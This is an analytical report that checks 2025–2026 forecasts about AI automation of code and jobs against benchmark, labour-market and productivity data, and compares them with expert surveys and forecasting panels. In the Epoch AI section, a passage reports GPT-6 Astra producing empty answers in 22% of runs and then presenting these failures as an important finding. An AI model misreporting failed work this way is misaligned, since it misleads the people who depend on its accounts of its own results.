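Epoch AI has tested this by giving models the work of its own staff. In February 2026 one of its researchers, Anson Ho, tried to automate his job. The AI failed every task, though he expected that to change by the end of the decade. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) later described a larger set of tests, which included designing graphics, planning research and analysing data. For each task, the testers listed what they would expect from a human employee and graded the AI's work by hand against the list. A score of 100% meant that Epoch could safely hand the task to the AI. The October round used 11 tasks and six models, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

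The two best models in that round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Hong and colleagues warned that this doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to automating the work, because they may have met the easier requirements first. Some of the models' mistakes were serious. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited response length so tightly that 22% of its runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

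Epoch repeated the test with six newer models in November. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reported that none of them met the standard for employees on any task. Fable 5.2 came closest, averaging 82%, while GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65%. On research tasks the models tended to reuse existing ideas, stick with their first attempt and miss the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. Two Claude models did reach the level Epoch expects of a contractor on one task, analysing a data centre.

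The November result is strong evidence that the best public models could not yet replace a researcher at Epoch without supervision. It is weaker evidence about entry-level office jobs, the jobs Amodei was worried about. Epoch's employees do unusually open-ended work, and a model that can't plan a good experiment might still be able to process invoices. Complete failure was also more likely because Epoch had already dropped a task that AI could usually do, making basic charts. Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.

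The Remote Labor Index covers a broader range of work, including architecture, video, audio, graphic design and web apps. AI agents attempt freelance projects that professionals have already completed for pay, and human judges decide whether a client would accept the AI's version as at least as good as the professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent completed 2.5% of projects to this standard at the benchmark's release, and that Claude Fable 5 later completed 15.8%. Opus 4.8 completed 8.3% and GPT-5.5 completed 6.3%. Part of the gain came from better software around the models.

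A sixfold rise is very fast, and much of it is outside programming, which is evidence that AI is not improving only at code. But the best agent still failed on more than five projects in six. Together with Epoch's results, this shows that Shumer's six-month rule was wrong as a general claim. Some things that partly worked in February, such as simple charts, became reliable by the autumn, but many did not.

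Whether AI is capable of "massive disruption" at the end of 2026 therefore depends on what the phrase means. If it means that AI can do most office jobs without supervision, the answer is no. If it means only that AI can do enough of the tasks for firms to need far fewer people once they reorganise, that is plausible for software and some customer service, but nobody has shown it for office work as a whole. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton business school, asked whether the newest models were as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, which is close to the first meaning. He answered "almost", but still found areas where AI fell well short of people, and noted that using a computer is only one part of most jobs.

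### Amodei's forecast about code

Amodei's first dated forecast was about programming. In March 2025 he told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months (June to September 2025) and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve (March 2026). He also said that programmers would still have to decide what the software should do.

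Amodei did not limit the forecast to Anthropic, and it was wrong for the software industry as a whole. In April 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, estimated that AI had written 20% to 30% of the code in the company's repositories. For the forecast to be right about companies like Microsoft, that share would have had to at least triple in about five months.

In October 2025 Amodei said that the forecast had come true inside Anthropic and at some of the companies it worked with. Anthropic's later figures cast doubt on even that claim. Salvatico's *Claude já escreve 80% do código da Anthropic e assusta a empresa* (2026) reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its production systems in May 2026. The share passed 90% in September 2026, according to TecStudio's *Claude já escreve 90% do código da Anthropic com produtividade 45x maior* (2026).

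| Date | Forecast or reported share |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Amodei forecasts 90% in three to six months |
| September 2025 | The six months end |
| October 2025 | Amodei says Anthropic has reached 90% |
| May 2026 | Anthropic reports more than 80% |
| September 2026 | Anthropic reports more than 90% |

Amodei may have been counting differently in October 2025. Programmers write a lot of code that never reaches a finished product, such as quick scripts for a single experiment, and AI probably took over that kind first. Some teams may also have passed 90% long before the whole company did. On the later, stricter count, Anthropic reached 90% eighteen months after the forecast, three times the longest period he had allowed. It also missed the March 2026 date for essentially all code.

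Amodei was right about the direction but much too early about the date, even at a company that makes one of the best coding models and has every reason to use it. Still, a shift this large within eighteen months would have surprised most people in early 2025, and scoring the prediction only as a miss would leave that out.

The share of code that AI writes is also a poor measure of how much of a programmer's job it has taken over. TecStudio's article gives a 45-fold rise in productivity at Anthropic, but METR estimated in October that the company's overall progress was only about twice as fast as before. Someone still has to choose what to build, wait for experiments to run and find out why the results look odd, so if AI writes 90% of the code, the company doesn't necessarily need 90% fewer programmers.

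### Amodei's forecast about jobs

In May 2025 Amodei told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. That range runs from May 2026 to May 2030, so the forecast can't be proved wrong until May 2030. Rogelberg reported that Amodei was already backing away from the forecast by May 2026.

Amodei described what AI "could" do, but Shumer repeated the forecast as a prediction of what AI "will" do, which is a much stronger claim. Amodei gave no probability, so his original forecast can't be given a Brier score, even in 2030.

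AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs without raising unemployment to the forecast 10–20%. Suppose those jobs make up 10% of all employment. If half of them disappear and none of the displaced workers find other work, unemployment rises by about five percentage points, from 4% to 9%. It would reach 10–20% only if AI also eliminated many jobs above entry level, or in businesses that depend on the displaced workers' spending. If the displaced workers took worse jobs instead, the unemployment rate could stay almost the same.

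### Unemployment in November 2026

The unemployment rate fell to 4.0% in November 2026, and employers cut 6,000 jobs when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) attributes the lower rate to people leaving the labour force, which had shrunk by a million over the year. If workers who lost their jobs to AI had given up looking for work, the official unemployment rate would not count them.

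The economist Guy Berger thinks this interpretation is mistaken. Berger (2026) explains in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)* that the Bureau of Labor Statistics adopts new population estimates every January but doesn't revise the earlier figures to match. This mismatch makes the labour force appear to shrink. In an experimental series that corrects for it, the labour force grew by 337,000 over the year. The share of people in their prime working years with jobs held steady at 80.7% in November. That share falls when people lose their jobs, whether or not they keep looking for work.

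Berger found that the number of people out of work for 15 weeks or more had barely changed. Fewer people were unemployed for short periods, so those who remained had been looking for work longer on average. The typical unemployed person had been looking for 12.2 weeks, the longest in five years, and 28% had been looking for at least 27 weeks.

Job growth was nevertheless slow, at an average of 58,000 a month over six months. The automation commission's 1966 formula helps explain why unemployment could fall anyway. Output per hour rose by 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, and the labour force, about 170 million people, grew by only 0.2%. At these rates, if working hours stay the same, the economy has to grow by about 2.3% a year to stop unemployment from rising, compared with a little over 4% in the 1960s. Berger links the labour force's slow growth to immigration policy.

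Unemployment was therefore lower than when Amodei made his forecast. A rate of 10% would mean roughly ten million more people out of work. Unemployment could still reach that level before 2030, since it rose from 5% to 10% in less than two years during the financial crisis. But no such rise had begun by November 2026.

The headline rate can't show how many jobs AI has eliminated, because it combines losses in some places with gains in others. Some of the gains come from AI. Rainey credits heavy investment in AI with helping manufacturers add 13,000 jobs in November. Some of that work will end once companies finish building their data centres, but they will keep running the software in them.

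### Young workers in exposed occupations

If AI is replacing beginners, the effect should appear first among young people in the jobs AI does best. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) looked for this effect in the records of ADP, a company that runs payrolls for millions of American workers. The paper ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do, and tracked employment by age group from late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to July 2025.

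Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell 13% relative to the least exposed. Older workers in the same occupations didn't see a similar decline. The losses were largest where people used AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them learn or check their work. Wages changed little, which suggests firms adjusted mainly by hiring fewer beginners.

Some firms may have been struggling for other reasons. Interest rates had risen sharply, and many technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing more and less exposed workers within the same firm, so a bad year for the whole firm would not explain the gap. They also found the same pattern when they left out technology companies. But a firm might cut junior analysts before junior technicians for reasons unrelated to AI, and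 they did not observe which firms were using AI. The study shows that young workers in exposed jobs were hurt, and AI is a plausible but unproven cause.

The Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, looked at the whole workforce instead and found little. In *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025), its researchers measured how much the mix of occupations had changed since ChatGPT's release, using a dissimilarity index:

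index = ½ × Σ |share of workers in an occupation now − its share at the start|

Suppose three occupations account for 50%, 30% and 20% of workers at first, and 45%, 30% and 25% later. The changes add up to ten percentage points. Half of that is five, so 5% of workers would have to switch occupations to restore the original mix. The researchers compared the recent change in the mix with the changes that followed the arrival of personal computers and the internet. The mix had been changing slightly faster than in the internet's early years, but the faster change began before ChatGPT, so AI can't have started it.

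The two studies can both be right. If young workers in highly exposed jobs make up 1% of all workers, a 13% fall in their employment removes about 0.13% of total jobs. That would barely change a national measure, even though it would be a serious problem for people leaving university.

Both sets of figures end in 2025, before the release of the models that prompted Shumer's essay, so they can't show how the much stronger models of 2026 affected hiring.

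### Call centres

Call centres should be among the first workplaces to show job losses from AI, because the work happens by screen or phone and companies can measure it easily. Revelio Labs (2026), in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, reported that employment in October was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots.

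The decline works out to about 2% a year. To lose half its jobs in five years, the industry would have to shrink by about 13% a year. The decline could speed up, but so far it is much too slow to fit Amodei's forecast, even in a line of work that suits AI unusually well.

The timing makes AI a plausible cause, though companies have also moved customers to websites and apps. Moving jobs to cheaper countries could explain some of the losses in rich ones, but not the fall in the worldwide total. Call centres and related businesses in the Philippines added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to the country's industry association (The Straits Times, *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?*, 2026).

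Revelio's data also show pay cuts, which unemployment figures don't measure. In the middle-income countries Revelio studied, half of the call-centre workers who moved on found other jobs in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay.

### Productivity

If AI were replacing large numbers of workers, each remaining worker should be producing more. Suppose unemployment rose from 4% to 10% while the economy produced the same amount. Output per worker would rise by 6.7%, because 90 of every 100 people in the labor force would be producing what 96 did before. Spread over three years, that would add about 2.2 percentage points to annual productivity growth.

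Nothing like that had happened by late 2026. In November, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour at nonfarm businesses had risen 2.1%. That was at the low end of the range for the past two years and below the sector's postwar rate of 2.5% a year.

Company accounts support the same conclusion. Linford (2026), in *Margins stay flat outside big tech as workers gain leverage*, reports an analysis by the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, covering 493 companies outside the seven largest technology firms. Neither their profit margins nor their inflation-adjusted revenue per worker had risen. If these companies had replaced many employees with AI while selling as much as before, revenue per worker should have risen.

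Productivity figures would not show every effect of AI, though. Firms may pass savings on to customers through lower prices, which would hold down margins and revenue. They may also be spending time and money on AI before seeing the benefit, as factories did with electricity. And 2.1% growth could include a contribution from AI that weakness elsewhere has offset. The figures rule out a huge effect across the economy so far, but not a modest one.

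### The claims in December 2026

In the table, a range of dates runs from the earliest to the latest deadline that the wording allows.

| Claim | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Shumer: AI does the technical work of his job | Already true in February 2026 | Plausible, and other AI engineers report similar experiences, but he published no records |
| Shumer: what half works now will be near perfect in six months | August 2026 | Wrong as a general rule, right for some simple tasks |
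| Shumer: the capability for "massive disruption" could exist | End of 2026 | Not shown for office work in general, plausible for software |
| Shumer: AI works independently for days | February 2027 | True early on METR's tasks, at 50% success |
| Shumer: other desk jobs go the way of his | February 2027 to February 2031 | Not yet due |
| Amodei: AI writes 90% of code | June to September 2025 | Wrong for the industry, about a year late at Anthropic |
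| Amodei: AI may write essentially all code | March 2026 | Missed, even at Anthropic |
| Amodei: half of entry-level white-collar jobs could go | May 2026 to May 2030 | Open; some evidence of weaker hiring of young workers, none of losses on this scale |
| Amodei: unemployment could reach 10–20% | May 2026 to May 2030 | Open; the US rate is 4.0% |

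## How do insiders' forecasts compare with expert surveys and forecasting panels?

People who write insider warnings choose what to predict and how to word it, so their records are hard to compare with anyone else's. In expert surveys and forecasting panels, everyone answers the same questions. An expert survey polls many AI researchers. A forecasting panel is a group that gives probabilities on fixed questions. Many panels include superforecasters, who have a proven record of accurate probability forecasts but usually work outside the field.

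### Predictions before the large surveys

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, some dating back to the 1950s. More than a third of the forecasters expected it 15 to 25 years after they wrote. A date in that range is soon enough to interest an audience, but few people will remember to check the prediction when the time comes.

Armstrong and Sotala became better known for another finding, that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. Katja Grace, who has led several large surveys of AI researchers, reported in 2016 that this finding came from a misread spreadsheet column, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. They had taken the column to show who was an expert, but it recorded how each person had arrived at a date. Their analysis therefore doesn't show whether experts differed from non-experts.

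Polls of specialists are almost as old as insiders' forecasts. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) describes one that Donald Michie took in 1972 at a lecture series at University College London. Most respondents thought that something like human-level AI was at least 50 years away, and they were right. In 1965, Herbert Simon had predicted that machines would reach that level within 20 years. The comparison slightly favors the poll, though, because "50 years or more" covers every later date.

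Results also depend on who answers. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which the median respondent gave even odds of "high-level machine intelligence" by 2040 to 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (Walsh, 2017) points out that only 29 of the survey's 170 respondents came from a list of the 100 most cited AI authors. The largest group, 72 people, had attended a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI). People who choose to work on AGI probably expect it sooner than other AI researchers do.

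### Surveys of published AI researchers

Later surveys avoided this problem by inviting everyone who had recently published at the main AI conferences, or a random half of them. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first of these surveys, from 2016. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports one from 2019, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports two more, from 2022 and 2023.

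| Survey | Responses | Response rate | Even odds that machines can do all tasks | Even odds that machines can do all jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2019 | 524, of which 296 had usable forecasts | 20% | 2060 (easier definition) | |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

The "all tasks" column refers to high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI. In the three surveys Grace led, HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". These tasks include physical work such as surgery and plumbing. Respondents were to consider only whether machines could do the work, not whether anyone would use them.

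Each respondent gave three points on a curve, such as a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2090. Grace and her co-authors fitted a smooth curve to each respondent's points, averaged the curves, and read off the year in which the average reached 50%. This year isn't quite the date the middle respondent would give, although people often call it the median forecast.

The forecast date moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years in the fourteen months to October 2023, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT. Researchers who had presumably followed the field closely for years changed their forecasts after a product launch that the public also saw. They had either not expected it or not understood what it would mean.

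Before that, some researchers had instead been moving their forecasts later. Zhang and colleagues contacted the 2016 respondents again in 2019 and could match 49 of them to their earlier answers. This group's forecast moved from 2062 to 2076, although with so few people the change could be due to chance.

Low response rates would matter most if people with strong views were more likely to reply. Grace and colleagues paid participants $50 each in 2023 and told them only that the topic was the future of AI progress. Just 8% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive, so enthusiasts and worriers did not dominate the sample. However, the share of respondents who worked in industry was only 61% of the share in a sample of people who did not reply, so the surveys under-represent the sort of people who write insider warnings.

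The 2023 results are also old by the standards of AI. Grace commented in July 2025 on the forum post *AI researcher surveys with similar results to Katja Grace* that results from 2024 "should be out soon". But in early 2026 Sarma and colleagues still treated the 2023 survey as the most recent large one. No large survey of this kind covers AI researchers' views of the models of 2025 and 2026.

### How wording changes the answers

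Half of the respondents in Grace's surveys gave the number of years until HLMI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave the chance that it would be feasible within certain numbers of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. These are two ways of describing the same probability curve, so the answers should agree. In 2023, the first group's answers put a 50% chance 17 years away, while the second group's put it 34 years away.

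The survey's published date of 2047 combines the answers to two wordings of the question, because nobody knows which wording produces better forecasts. A reader could fairly quote either 2040 or 2057 from the same survey.

The difference between forecasts for tasks and jobs is larger still. Some respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, while others estimated this for every occupation. Because occupations are made up of tasks, machines that can do every task should also be able to do every job. Yet the 2023 dates were 69 years apart, 2047 for tasks and 2116 for jobs. Grace and colleagues could not fully explain this. The people asked about jobs had first considered particular ones, such as surgeon and truck driver, and may have thought of difficulties that people asked about "every task" did not.

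The method of combining answers also affects the forecast. In a 2016 survey, researchers forecast when AI would outperform professional game testers on all Atari games. Grace and colleagues averaged the researchers' probability curves and got a 50% chance by early 2025. Zhang and colleagues took the median of the numbers that define each curve and got a 50% chance by late 2033 from the same survey.

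Forecasts also varied with respondents' backgrounds. In 2016, researchers who took their first degree in Asia put HLMI 30 years away, while those who took theirs in North America put it 74 years away. Neither seniority nor citation count made a clear difference. If knowledge of AI drove the forecasts, one would expect experience to matter more than where someone studied.

### Milestones that AI has since reached

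The surveys also covered narrower tasks, and some of those forecasts can now be checked. The forecast date in the table is the year by which the combined answers implied a 50% chance that AI could do the task.

| Task | Survey | Forecast date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best players at new Angry Birds levels | 2016 | 2019 | Not reached by mid-2022 |
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2016 | 2020 | AI beat top professionals in July 2019 |
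| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2016 | 2022 | Researchers still expected it in the future in 2023 |
| Outperform professional testers on all Atari games | 2016 | 2025 | March 2020 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam competition | 2016 | 2050 | Late 2025 |
| Routinely choose and prove theorems fit for top journals | 2016 | About 2060 | Largely reached in October 2026 |
| The same | 2023 | 2045 | |
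| Solve a long-standing open problem without human help | 2023 | 2050 | October 2026 |

Most of the 2016 and 2023 questions were about when a well-resourced laboratory could do the task within a year if it chose to. A task might therefore be feasible before anyone does it, so the mathematics forecasts that were too late may have been off by even more than they appear. The Angry Birds forecasts are also somewhat more excusable, since no large company seems to have tried very hard to win at the game.

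The Putnam is a mathematics competition for North American undergraduates. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper, on which the best student scored 90. The 2016 survey's forecast was therefore about 25 years too late. By 2019 researchers had brought the forecast date forward by 29 years, according to Zhang and colleagues, who used their own method for both surveys. Answers still varied widely, with a median of 12.5 years and a high of 400 among 22 people who gave a number of years for even odds.

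Researchers surveyed in 2023 were still far too cautious about when AI would do research mathematics. They expected AI to take 22 years to prove publishable theorems and 27 years to solve an open problem, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The results included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which had been a central open question about which problems computers can solve even approximately (Aaronson, 2026, *The Mathocalypse*).

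This closely matches the wording of the 2023 question, which described giving an AI a list of famous unsolved problems and having it solve one "without more input from humans". It is less clear whether the theorem milestone was met, because it required the AI to come up with the theorems as well as prove them, and OpenAI supplied the problems. A strict grader might also not count a success rate of about 9% as routine, though few mathematicians could match it on problems of this kind.

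The forecasts were also wrong about the order of events. In 2023 researchers expected machines to outperform people at every task three years before machines solved a famous open problem in mathematics. Instead, AI solved such problems while still failing at much of the ordinary professional work that Epoch AI and the Center for AI Safety tested. A computer can check a proof, just as it can test code, and this gives a model a clear signal to learn from. Researchers seem to have expected mathematics to take longer because they saw great mathematics as close to the highest form of intelligence.

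A newer panel also expected slower progress than occurred. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. These are seven famous math problems, each with a $1 million prize. One of them, the Riemann hypothesis, was proved with AI in November 2026.

For an event that happened, a forecast of 60% has a squared error of only 0.16, which is respectable, but that score doesn't reflect how soon the event came. The proof came about a year after the forecast. If the chance had been the same every year, 60% over 15 years would mean about 6% a year, since 1 − 0.4^(1/15) ≈ 0.06.

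AI researchers have also expected some advances too soon. Zhang and colleagues added up the probabilities that the 2016 respondents gave to a set of milestones occurring by the start of 2022. The forecasts implied that about four would occur, and two did. That is too optimistic, though the difference could be due to chance. Of 18 tasks that appeared in both the 2016 survey and the later ones, researchers moved the date later for 15. They had expected laundry-folding robots and an unbeatable Angry Birds player too soon, but progress in mathematics far too late.

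### A tournament on existential risk

The surveys polled only AI researchers, so they can't show whether other people would have forecast better. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, biology and general existential risk answered the same questions. They answered first alone and then in teams whose members tried to persuade one another.

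One question was when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. The specialists' median date was 2030 and the superforecasters' was 2035. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a model had solved five of that year's six problems, enough for gold. When the institute checked the early results in 2025, it reported the probability each group had given to AI winning gold by then.

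| Group | Probability of gold by 2025 | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.3% | 0.95 |
| Specialists | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| Someone who says 50% to everything | 50% | 0.25 |

Both groups forecast the event very badly. The specialists gave it nearly four times the probability that the superforecasters did, but still thought it very unlikely. Across four AI questions, including this one and others about mathematics and general knowledge benchmarks, the specialists gave an average probability of about 25% to what happened, and the superforecasters about 10%. Knowledge of the subject helped on these questions, but four is a small sample, and the questions are so closely related that one surprise about language models could make forecasts on all four wrong.

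The two groups were about equally accurate across all the tournament's short-term questions. Both overestimated progress in some climate technologies, so neither was sceptical of all new technology.

The groups disagreed much more about catastrophe. Grace and colleagues report that the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would drive humanity extinct by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI specialist at 3%. In their own 2023 survey, the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance that HLMI would have an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as extinction. Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance.

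Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% is therefore not unusual in size, but it covers a single decade, while most of the survey questions had no deadline. This makes his forecast much more pessimistic than the number alone suggests. Estimates also depend heavily on how the question is asked. In one experiment, the public's estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude, depending on whether people had first seen examples of unlikely events with their odds.

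### Forecasts for 2025

One-year forecasts are short enough to test fairly. The AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, collected forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people, mostly through its newsletter and X, and Epoch AI analysed the results. The forecasters were volunteers, and most of those with AI experience had five years or less. Their views were close to those in the insider warnings. Half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to something as bad as extinction.

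The last column shows how many of the forecasters' 80% ranges contained the true value, ideally about 80%.

| Question | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% ranges that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning engineering; 1 = human expert) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
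| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

Across all seven questions, about 77% of the forecasters' ranges contained the answer, so the group was close to well calibrated. They overestimated software repair and public concern, and underestimated hacking, computer use and, most of all, revenue. Revenue grew almost fivefold in a year, faster than even people who expected very rapid progress had predicted.

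The median forecast for FrontierMath was nearly perfect partly because of luck. OpenAI announced its o3 model, which scored about 24%, while people were still submitting forecasts. The median from before the announcement was so low that o3 had already beaten it by the end of 2024, according to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*. People who answered later overreacted and guessed too high, so the two groups' errors partly cancelled out in the combined median.

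Forecasters also estimated how likely OpenAI was to raise its assessment of how dangerous its models were. OpenAI did so in all three areas that could be scored.

| Area | Forecast probability of a higher rating | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 60% | 0.16 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 30% | 0.49 |
| Ability to act autonomously | 65% | 0.12 |

The average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time would earn. The forecasters had doubted that models would give real help to beginners trying to make such weapons. Three questions are too few to judge anyone's skill, but the result fits the rest of the survey. The group was good at extrapolating trends but worse at predicting what companies, customers and the public would do.

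### The panel of 2026

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly surveys several hundred specialists from industry, universities and policy, along with superforecasters and members of the public. Its experts expect AI use to grow substantially. In 2025 the median expert forecast that by 2030 AI would assist with 18% of American working hours, about four times the level at the time, and use 7% of US electricity.

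In April and May 2026, the panel forecast how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year, as measured on METR's tasks. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the record when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 hours and the median member of the public 3 hours. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

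The panel's forecast of a rise from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 hours by the end of December implies a doubling about every seven months, which matches METR's original trend. By the time of the survey, METR had already found a faster doubling time of 3.6 months, which would give about 7.6 hours by then. The superforecasters in effect extended the older trend just as much as the experts did.

Panel members have revised their views of how much AI will affect society by 2040. They rated its effect on a ten-point scale, on which credit cards score 7 and electricity scores 8. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, the average among experts who answered both times rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters' average rose almost twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89.

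### Company leaders' dates

The panel also predicted much later dates for AGI than the leaders of AI companies do. Elon Musk, an early backer of OpenAI who later founded xAI, wrote in May 2022 that AGI would arrive by 2029, according to *Timeline of AI timelines*. Gary Marcus offered to bet him $100,000 that it would not. Sam Altman told Bloomberg Businessweek in January 2025 that AGI would probably arrive during President Trump's term, which ends in January 2029. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said two months later that AGI was five to ten years away.

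| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Expected arrival | Milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | May 2022 | By 2029 | AGI |
| Altman | January 2025 | Before 2029 | AGI |
| Hassabis | March 2025 | 2030 to 2035 | AGI |
| Amodei | January 2026 | Possibly 2027 or 2028 | AI smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields |
| Superforecasters on the panel | Spring 2026 | 2047, if before 2100 | AI better than top professionals in all mainly non-physical jobs |
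| Experts on the panel | Spring 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 | The same |
| AI researchers | October 2023 | 2047 | Machines better and cheaper at every task |

Sarma and colleagues similarly wrote in early 2026 that some leaders of the main AI laboratories expected AGI in one to four years.

Some of the gap comes from comparing the early end of Amodei's range, "as little as 1–2 years", with a median of 2050. The panel's experts also gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039, assuming it arrives this century.

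The panel's dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert gave only an 80% chance. Without that assumption, the panel's median date moves from 2050 to roughly 2057. An overall chance of 50% requires a chance of 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 62.5% under the assumption, which is halfway between the 50% that experts gave for AGI by 2050 and the 75% they gave for 2065. The result is approximate because it combines medians from separate questions.

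Ordinary employees of AI companies may share their leaders' expectations. Anthropic (2026) reported in *The AI expectations gap* that 91% of the staff who answered its survey expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. Both groups answered in August, before the autumn's mathematical results. They largely agreed about what AI could already do, so they disagreed mostly about how fast it would improve.

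The 91% is the share of employees who expected such a discovery, not a probability. If every employee thought one was 60% likely, the survey would show 100% expecting it. A Nobel-worthy discovery is also a much narrower achievement than AGI, so an employee could expect one by 2030 and still agree with the panel about 2050.

### How much of the gap comes from definitions?

The panel set a high standard for AGI. A system must be on sale, cost no more than five times as much as human labour, and outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. More than half of the panel must also agree that AGI exists, and they might not agree until years after such a system arrives.

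Company leaders often use a looser definition, and a company may have such a system internally before anyone can buy it. Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast of 2027 concerns only AI research. A superhuman AI researcher could exist well before an AI that outperforms the best lawyers, teachers and fund managers, so their forecast and the panel's could both be right.

But definitions don't explain the whole gap. Amodei's "powerful AI" is not obviously easier to build than the panel's AGI, and some groups give very different dates for the same milestone. The AI Digest's forecasters used Grace's definition of HLMI, including physical work, and half of them expected it by 2030. A little over a year earlier, AI researchers had given 2047. Some of that 17-year difference may reflect progress between the two surveys, but much of it probably reflects who volunteers on X to answer questions about AI progress.

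The researchers' answers hardly followed the definitions. For their new respondents in 2019, Zhang and colleagues used an easier version of HLMI, in which machines need to beat the median worker at only 90% of economically relevant tasks. That should have produced an earlier date, but the forecast was 2060, compared with 2058 for the harder version in 2016, calculated by the same method. In 2023, asking about jobs instead of tasks should have made little difference, but it moved the forecast 69 years later. Respondents guessing about something decades away probably react more to a question's general impression than to its exact terms.

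Sarma and colleagues also found that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, still reach very different conclusions. In 2016, the date by which AI researchers saw a 50% chance of their own job being automated ranged from 2096 to 2140, depending on where they had studied. The *AI 2027* team now expects AI to surpass the best AI researchers in 2027. This disagreement is about how AI will develop and doesn't depend on how anyone defines AGI.

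### From next year's benchmarks to AGI

People who follow AI closely have a reasonable record on technical questions a year or so ahead. The AI Digest's volunteers were close on most benchmarks, and the tournament's specialists were less wrong about AI than its superforecasters. Company leaders did not answer those questions, so neither result shows that they forecast well. Amodei's short-range forecast about code, for example, was too early even for his own company.

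So far, good short-range forecasters don't agree about AGI, so others can't simply adopt their date. Epoch AI compared the benchmark forecasts of people who expected HLMI by 2030 with those of people who expected it later. The later group scored slightly better, averaging 0.059 against −0.014, but individual scores ran from about −6 to 2, so the difference could easily be due to chance. In the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute likewise found no clear link between short-term accuracy and people's estimates of existential risk. Zhang and colleagues found that a researcher's dates for milestones such as folding laundry or winning the Putnam did not predict the same researcher's date for HLMI.

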